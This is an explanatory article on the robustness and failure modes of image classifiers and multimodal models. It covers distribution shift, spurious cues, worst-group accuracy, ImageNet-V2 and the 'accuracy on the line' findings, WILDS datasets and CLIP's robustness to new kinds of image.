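# Robustness and failure modes of deep vision and multimodal models relative to their capabilities

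## What does it mean for a vision model to be reliable as well as capable?

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that gets information from images, such as by naming the animal in a photograph, finding a tumour in a scan, or marking the pedestrians in front of a car. Most such systems today are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that training sets from examples. Multimodal models take more than one kind of input, usually images and text, so a person can ask about a picture in ordinary language.

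Researchers compare vision and multimodal models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers. A model can score well on a benchmark and still not be dependable in use. In *Shift Happens*, a session at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ni and Goyal describe multimodal models that do well on curated benchmarks but often fail unpredictably in the real world, where inputs shift, data quality varies and one type of input may be missing.

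### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its neural network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The network computes a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. Training uses a large set of photographs that people have labelled. Each training step runs a small batch of them through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct labels received low probability. The step then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

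A model's success on its training images says very little about how it will perform on new ones. The online textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, notes that a program could memorise every training image with its label, score perfectly on those images, and still only guess on any new one. Researchers therefore split the images at random, train on one portion and measure performance on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces benchmarking to this method, in which researchers can do anything they like with the training set and then rank the models by their results on the test set.

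The test error of a classifier *f* on *n* held-out images *x*₁ … *x*ₙ with true labels *y*₁ … *y*ₙ is the fraction it gets wrong:

error = (1/*n*) × (number of images for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ)

A model's accuracy is one minus its error rate, the fraction of test images it misclassifies. This fraction estimates the error rate over the whole population of images from which the test set came, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/*n*) for *n* test images. With 2,500 images, that is one percentage point. With 10,000, two standard deviations are at most one point, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that many popular test sets are about this size. The calculation assumes that the test images played no part in choosing the model, which is no longer strictly true once developers have used a test score to design the next model.

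It also assumes that training images, test images and future images are all drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed). A random split guarantees this for the two halves of one collection, but not for the photographs that users will upload next year. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that if the distribution changes between training and testing, we can't conclude anything about accuracy without a further assumption about how the old and new data are related. Lecture slides from mlfoundations treat similar performance on new data from the same source as the least one should want from a classifier, and transfer to other test distributions as a separate question.

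*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right and slightly smaller. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, counting white pixels, or going by location. A randomly split test set has the same regularities, so all three rules score well on it, and adding more pictures from the same source would not show which rule a model uses. Testing that requires pictures that break the regularities. The location rule fails when shapes appear in new places, and the pixel-count rule fails when their sizes are random. A simple network trained on this data learns the location rule and does no better than chance once the shapes have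 moved.

Data from the same source as the training set is called in-distribution, and data from a different source is called out-of-distribution. The difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

### The models that recur

Convolutional networks were the standard vision models of the 2010s. They slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position, and stack many such layers; early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones to parts of objects (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). ResNets, which robustness experiments often test, add each block's input back to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable.

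*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches, and self-attention lets information pass between any two of them from the first layer on.

CLIP is a family of models with two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pulls the representations of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A CLIP model can then classify a photograph without a fixed list of labels, by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and choosing the closest match.

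A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder, often one from CLIP, to a large language model through a small connector that converts image features into inputs the language model can use. It then generates text one token at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. What the language model learned from text is useful but also a source of error.

Vision-language-action models are robot policies made by further training a VLM to output movements, so their perceptual mistakes affect how the robot moves. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most take camera images and an instruction as input, plus the robot's own state for manipulation tasks, and recent manipulation models output a short sequence of future actions at once. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), for example, the pre-trained model handles the next second of motion as a string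 of tokens, the same kind of unit it uses for text.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is how well a model performs on average on a standard test. Reliability is how dependably it performs that well across different conditions, inputs and repeated runs. Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns inputs, meaning how much of its accuracy the model keeps when they change in a specified way.

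Official definitions are similar but not identical. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance across a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC cites a quality model that classifies robustness under reliability.

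Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result;
- robustness, whether performance degrades gracefully when conditions change;
- predictability, whether the system's stated confidence indicates when it will fail;
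- safety, in the narrow sense of how bad the failures are.

They wrote about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, but the same reasoning applies to vision models. Suppose two systems each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails on the same fifth of them, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on repeated attempts at a single task. The first system scores a perfect 1 and the second scores 0.36. An operator can send the tasks that the first system always fails to a person, but can't do the same for the second because its failures are random.

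A "more robust" model can mean one that loses less accuracy when images get worse or one that is more accurate on the worse images, and much of the apparent disagreement about robustness comes from people using different definitions. Suppose model A drops from 90% to 70% accuracy on degraded images, while model B drops from 60% to 55%. Model B keeps about 92% of its accuracy and model A only 78%, so B is more robust by the first definition, but A is still right far more often on the degraded images. Effective robustness, which measures whether accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the standard score predicts, is one attempt at a fair comparison.

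### Kinds of failure

In its survey of earlier work, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) distinguishes between corruptions, changes of style or viewpoint, and worst-case adversarial changes. Failures that come from what the model has learned to rely on need two more categories.

A vision model can fail on good-quality images when they come from a different source than its training images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a face detector that works well on every benchmark but misses close-ups in which the face fills the frame, because the training set had none.

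A *corruption* is image damage not intended as an attack, such as blur, noise or resizing. For example, if a passenger photographs a street sign from a moving bus, the blur can change the model's reading of the sign even when a person can still make out the letters.

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a green field predicts a cow quite well. A correlation like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called spurious, and a decision rule that relies on it is called a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

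A VLM can give answers that do not depend on the image. For example, it may say that an unripe banana in a photo is yellow. That answer fits most bananas, and the model could have given it without seeing the photo. A VLM's language prior is what it would answer from the question and general knowledge alone.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. For instance, a user whose picture breaks a website's rules might search for a change to its pixels that is too small to see but makes the automatic filter accept the picture.

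The headings overlap. Dive into Deep Learning describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added synthetic images from a game engine to the training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. The failure involved both a new image source and a spurious cue. Adversarial inputs are somewhat different because someone selects them. An attacker looks for the images on which a model is weakest, so a model can cope with heavy fog and still have no defence against an attack.

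### Three scores for one model

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. It is the headline number on most benchmarks.

To measure worst-group accuracy, the tester divides the test set into groups, computes accuracy within each, and reports the lowest. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "cow" with "sand". According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the result indicates how a method would perform if the images it was given were heavily skewed towards its hardest subgroup.

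Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a perturbation budget. The budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, usually given in units of 1/255 of the intensity range. The robust accuracy figure is an upper limit because a better attack can only lower it.

Now for an invented model that tells cows from camels, with 1,000 test photographs:

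| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 480 | 474 | 98.75% |
| Cows on sand | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Camels on sand | 480 | 468 | 97.5% |
| Camels on grass | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 photographs into two classes with an average accuracy of 96%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, which is below chance. When a tester attacks every photograph with a budget of ε = 4/255, the model classifies 130 of them correctly, so its robust accuracy is 13%. All three figures are correct, and they describe the same model with the same weights.

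The average is high because 960 of the 1,000 photographs show the animal on its usual ground. If all four groups were equally common, the model would average about 72%, with its accuracy in each group unchanged. The 40% score is also less precise than the 96% score, because it is based on only 20 photographs. Its standard error is about 11 points, compared with roughly 0.6 for the 96%. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody thought to define, so we could not tell from this table if the model also failed on animals seen from behind.

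### The same 96% in three places

Software engineers have long held that a program's reliability depends on how people use it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that accuracy describes performance on one fixed dataset, which may not resemble the inputs the model receives in use, and that the same software can be far more reliable for one pattern of use than for another.

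In a photo search tool, a 4% error rate is mostly a nuisance. A user who searches for "cow" and sees a camel among the results can scroll past it. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide here, provided the user's photographs resemble the test set. Somebody who keeps cattle near a beach would see a much higher error rate if the test set has few pictures of cows on sand.

A hospital has more reason to ask where the 4% of errors fall. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a 2019 paper on training for the worst group, mentions that medical data can be grouped by image artifacts and patient demographics. An average can hide a group for which the model is nearly useless. The kind of error matters too, since a false alarm wastes a doctor's time but a missed tumour may be fatal. NIST recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use and allows for separate results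 by segment of the data. For a hospital, that would mean testing on its own scanners and patients rather than relying on a score from another hospital's archive.

In a car, the model classifies a stream of frames, and nobody checks each answer before the car acts on it. At ten frames a second, a 4% error rate comes to one wrong frame every two and a half seconds. Software can remove most randomly scattered errors by combining neighbouring frames, but low sun on a wet road can make a hundred frames in a row wrong in the same way, and combining those does not help. Anybody can also tamper with road signs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that in systems that act, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which an average of right and wrong answers cannot show. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat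 any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, because otherwise a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look excellent.

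## How much accuracy is lost when the photographs come from a new source?

The mildest change of source is a second test set collected by the same procedure as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made such sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most heavily used image collections in computer vision. In ImageNet's standard test, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and thrones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its pictures have about a hundredth as many pixels. By 2019 researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that repeated tuning had fitted the models to those particular images.

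### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues collected new pictures from the original sources. For CIFAR-10, they used an archive called Tiny Images, and two of the researchers labelled the candidates themselves. For ImageNet, they used the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only pictures from around the same period as ImageNet's. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and pick out every picture that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who pick a picture is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate which selection frequencies were normal for each class, and they drew ten new pictures per class to match. The new ImageNet set, called ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 pictures, and the new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000.

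Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the figures and adds a column for the new error rate divided by the old one.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Gap (points) | New errors ÷ old errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
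| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Drops this large can't be due to chance, since the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Either years of tuning had inflated the old scores, or the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones. Recht and colleagues compared many models to find out which. The newest models generally lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning were to blame, because they came after the most rounds of it. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking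 of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that this comparison would miss overfitting that inflated every model's old score by the same number of points.

### Were the new pictures simply harder?

Their leading explanation was that people had chosen the pictures slightly differently. To see how much this matters, they built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the matched set, 3.2 points below on pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above on the ten most-selected pictures in each class. The researchers had checked the labels in all of these sets by hand. A detail of data cleaning therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few of similar strength.

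Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so a measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. The Flickr candidates included many doubtful pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture that scores 0.75 is therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 0.75 than above it, while the reverse is true of an ImageNet picture with the same score.

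Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will still land tails half the time in future flips. In a simple version of their model, the fraction of the matched set that has the intended quality is *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*), where *n* is the number of workers per picture and *α* and *β* describe the candidate pool. With ten workers and *α* = *β* = 2, as in their illustration, this fraction is about 71%. The remaining 29% is no better than the unfiltered pool.

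"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reports a new measurement of selection frequency, the share of workers who say a picture matches its label, using 40 workers per picture. The average was 85.2% for the original ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas the study that introduced ImageNet-V2 had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to have the same mix of selection frequencies as the original cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 percentage points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise that remains even with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6. The paper's final estimate is that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 are still unexplained.

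The exact figure depends on how one models the noise, but even the simplest correction removes half of the drop. The 11 to 14 point drop therefore overstates how much accuracy models lose on new photographs of the same kind. It is less clear what counts as a harder picture. In a CIFAR-10 test, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even when the comparison used the pictures that were hardest for models.

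### Accuracy on the line

Engstrom's correction concerns the size of the drop. A separate finding is that a model's original score closely predicts its drop, and this holds well beyond rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by the most similar training pictures. They scored each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from a different source, then plotted the two scores against each other.

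The accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A straight line on an ordinary percentage scale has to end where accuracy reaches 100%, but the probit has no upper limit. On this scale the points lie very close to a straight line.

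R² measures how closely the scores follow the line, as the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for. Across 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, R² was 0.996. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 0.997 on another rebuilt test set and 0.991 on ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels. It was also 0.990 on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, so the pattern isn't limited to natural changes.

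Miller and colleagues then varied the models' size, the optimisation method and the hyperparameters (settings that developers tune by hand). They scored each network after every pass through the training data, and also trained models on random samples of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy changed, but the results stayed close to the same line, with an R² of 0.99 each time.

### Why ordinary improvements move a model along the line

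Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty *t*, that each model has a single skill *s*, and that the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the inverse of the probit). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the model's accuracy on that set satisfies

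probit(accuracy) = (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)

The old and new test sets have different values of *μ* and *σ*, but the model has the same *s* on both. Eliminating *s* from the two equations leaves

probit(new) = *u* × probit(old) + *v*, with *u* = √(*σ*₁² + 1) / √(*σ*₂² + 1) and *v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₂² + 1)

Longer training, better hyperparameters or more pictures from the same source can raise *s*, but they don't change *u* and *v*, which depend only on the difficulty of the test pictures. Both scores therefore rise together, and the model moves up along the same line.

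The assumption that skill is a single number could fail, because a model could be good at the old pictures in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Miller and colleagues offer a reason why this might rarely show. In their model, the pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. A change of source shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor *α*, widens them by a factor *γ*, and shifts their centres in a random direction. When *d* is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the shift makes hardly any difference to any classifier. The changes in distance and width affect all classifiers alike. Accuracy on the new source plotted against accuracy on the old one therefore falls close to a line on the probit scale with slope *α*/*γ*, and typical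 departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*.

On this account, more data from the old source cannot raise a model above the line relating accuracy on old and new photographs, because that data contains no information about the direction of the shift. Data from other sources might raise it. An adversary who chooses the direction after seeing the classifier might move the model below the line.

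Miller and colleagues present the theory only as a candidate explanation, and real photographs don't form the round clouds of data it assumes. They tested its prediction that random noise of equal strength in every direction should disrupt the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and noisy pictures, while noise with the same pattern of correlations as the pictures should preserve it. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with the equal-strength noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

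### Measuring robustness from the line

If a higher standard score alone brings a higher score on new data, then a rise in the new score doesn't show that a model has become more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, subtract what the line predicts. They call the remainder *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − baseline(standard accuracy)

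Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data from the new source. A model's baseline is the shifted accuracy that a line fitted to models without special robustness training predicts from its standard accuracy.

Take an invented line:

probit(shifted) = −0.30 + 0.90 × probit(standard)

A standard accuracy of 76% has a probit of 0.706. Multiplying by 0.90 and subtracting 0.30 gives 0.336, which converts back to 63%. The same steps for other models give:

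| Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy on the line | Gap (points) | Shifted errors ÷ standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 13 | 1.3 |
| 76% | 63% | 13 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 97% | 92% | 5 | 2.7 |

A model with 76% accuracy on the standard test and 68% on the shifted one would have an effective robustness of about 5 points. A model with 90% and 80% would have almost none, although it classifies many more of the shifted pictures correctly.

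The same line in the table can also support opposite conclusions about progress. As standard accuracy rises from 76% to 90%, the gap falls from 13 points to 10, so the better model looks more robust. But the ratio of its error rate on shifted pictures to its standard error rate rises from 1.5 to 2, so a user who expects the standard error rate is in for a worse surprise. The real ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures from 2019 show the same pattern, with the gap shrinking and the ratio growing as models improved. The error rate on the new pictures also fell, from 56% for AlexNet to under 28% for the best network, and for most purposes that matters more than either the gap or the ratio.

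Taori and colleagues applied their measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most techniques intended to make models robust did not make them more robust to natural changes of source. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though in 2020 its effect was small. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line for ImageNet-V2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above. A large quantity of data was not enough by itself, since of two networks trained with Google's collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.23 below.

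A technique can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested models on short video clips, scoring each clip by the model's worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. Models with adversarial training were on average 6.7 points above the line on one set of clips, but a ResNet-50 trained this way was on average 8.5 points less accurate on those clips than the same network without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that a technique causes. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

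Pre-training a model on another dataset also does not reliably move it off the line relating accuracy on the old and new test sets. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet scored higher on both CIFAR-10 test sets, but stayed on the line after further training on CIFAR-10. Without that further training, the same networks were clearly above the line, and two CLIP models given only descriptions of the classes were slightly above it.

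### Camera traps, satellites and hospitals

A rebuilt ImageNet is an artificial case, since classifying its images has no practical use. Earlier benchmarks also often relied on edited pictures, such as the birds on swapped backgrounds in Waterbirds. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead assembled ten datasets with changes of source that users face in practice. Koh and colleagues identified these changes with specialists in each field, then substantially modified most of the datasets to make the changes clearer and to standardise the format and the splits.

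Their wildlife dataset has about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A model must identify which of 182 species appears in photographs from cameras that were not in its training data. Each camera has its own angle, lighting and vegetation, and some animals are common at one site and absent at another. The score is macro F1, which averages over species rather than photographs, so a model cannot do well by recognising only the common species and missing the rare ones, which conservationists usually care about most.

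In the satellite dataset, a model classifies about 524,000 images by land use, choosing from 62 types such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. It is trained on images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 and later. Koh and colleagues report accuracy for whichever of five world regions the model does worst on, because the training data has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. In their example, a model is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

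The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. A model decides whether each patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Half of them contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

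On all ten WILDS datasets, models with standard training scored substantially lower on the new source than on the old one, and the training methods then available for handling such shifts did not close the gap. These datasets are not a representative sample of source changes, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if performance dropped. They list several that they excluded because it did not, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places. Moving to a new city or camera can evidently be harmless, but we cannot estimate how often from WILDS.

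Miller and colleagues checked whether two of these datasets follow the line. Satellite images fit it closely, with an R² of 0.984 over 162 models, even though the score is for the worst region and the test images are years newer. Camera-trap images fit less well. Models with ImageNet pre-training follow one line, with an R² of 0.881, and models without it follow a different one, with an R² of only 0.536. They suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras at unfamiliar angles but would not help with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

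### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital does not follow a line when plotted against accuracy at the training hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. ImageNet pre-training didn't help, and heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

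The cause is uncertain. One possibility is that patches from the same slide resemble one another, so hundreds of thousands of patches amount to far fewer independent examples. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures, and the scores did become more scattered. Published accuracy would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between such models. Effective robustness doesn't help either, because it is measured from a trend line and these scores don't follow one.

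In other cases the line slopes downward, so models that are more accurate on the original source are less accurate on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced this effect in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) by combining wrong labels with a misleading cue. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest, continuing until each network matched every training label, including the wrong ones. They also coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. The test digits were correctly labelled, and colour predicted their labels less well. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on data like the training set also did better on the test digits, but when many were wrong, those networks did worse.

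The trend also reversed in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where Sanyal and colleagues had tied the type of building to the region and added label noise with a probability of one half. The reversal required the link to region, the label noise, and training until the network had fitted every wrong label. With correct labels the trend was positive, and with noisy labels it was weaker but still positive if training stopped earlier.

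One proposed explanation is that models memorise wrong labels. To fit a wrong label, a network must use features unrelated to the class. This does little harm on new data from the same source, where those features behave as before. When the source changes, many small dependences on irrelevant features can add up to an error. In a linear version of the problem, the probability of misclassifying a picture that the model used to get right is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses and how heavily it relies on them. In the accompanying simulations, more training data raised accuracy on the original source but lowered it elsewhere, because it also brought more wrong labels to memorise.

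Noise with a probability of one half is far more than a carefully built dataset contains, and the link between region and building was artificial. The experiments show that a reversal is possible and what it requires, but they don't show that it is common. Still, large datasets collected automatically from the web contain wrong labels, and big networks often fit their training data completely.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when a misleading cue is present, accuracy on one subgroup plotted against accuracy on another forms a moon-shaped curve instead of a line. Because labels for a new source are expensive, a popular shortcut is to estimate accuracy there from how often pairs of models agree, which requires no labels. This works almost perfectly when there are no misleading cues, but when there are, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve, so the estimate would be too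 optimistic.

### Does the line still hold?

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts the older measurements but questions what they prove. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks show a rising line, where models that are more accurate at the original source are also more accurate at the new one, because the new data does not change misleading cues in a harmful way. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by looking for grass will still pass if the cows in the new photographs stand on grass. They therefore reject a rising line as evidence that models rarely rely on such cues, even though relying on them should raise accuracy at the original source and lower it elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the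 assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined subsets of existing test sets instead. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for examples on which models with higher standard accuracy are no longer more accurate. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and their examples shared recognisable features. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the models that were best at reading chest X-rays from one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, though their average performance there still looked good.

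A search like this will find an unfavourable subset in almost any large dataset, if only by chance, so finding one proves little. Its size and coherence are better evidence, and a subset containing three quarters of a hospital's patients is hard to attribute to chance. The result is compatible with everything Miller and colleagues measured, because a line fitted to average accuracies does not determine accuracy on particular subsets.

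The line may not extend to worst-group accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models when the mix of labels from each data source changes, compares worst-group accuracy before and after such a change. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the score before the change did not reliably predict the score after it. The size of the change was a much better predictor. Five runs is a small sample, but the result agrees with what Koh and colleagues saw on WILDS.

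## Did training on web-scale data make models robust to new kinds of image?

Almost all the models behind the trend lines of 2020 and 2021 were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their weakness on other images could have come from ImageNet rather than from deep networks in general. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP on 400 million web images with their accompanying text, then tested it on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

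Researchers call this *zero-shot classification*. CLIP compares the picture with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a banana", so a new test needs only a new list of class names. A zero-shot model also cannot learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, though Radford and colleagues caution that it can still rely on misleading cues that ImageNet shares with the web.

### CLIP and an equally accurate ResNet

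The best CLIP model had the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101, so ImageNet accuracy can't explain why their results differed on other tests.

| Test | Pictures | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | The rebuilt test set | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, patterns and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
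| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and on random backgrounds | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Across these five shifted tests and two sets of video frames, the CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the difference, because the makers of that test kept only photographs that a ResNet-50, a smaller version of the ResNet-101, had misclassified. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so CLIP's 88.9% on it doesn't show that paintings are easier to classify than photographs.

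CLIP's training data might have included some of the test pictures. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over 35 test datasets and found that a median of 2.2% of a dataset's pictures had near copies in the training data. Leaving these pictures out rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and never by more than 0.6. ObjectNet had no copies because its pictures are newer than CLIP's training data. The detector may have missed some duplicates, and nobody could check 400 million training images by hand.

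### Which ingredient made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, learning from text instead of labels, describing the classes in words at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP on matched and mismatched image-text pairs. They compared models by effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the ImageNet line.

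Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation for the added robustness. Training on more or fewer images sampled at random from one collection changes a model's accuracy on both the standard test and new kinds of image, but the relationship between the two accuracies still follows the same line.

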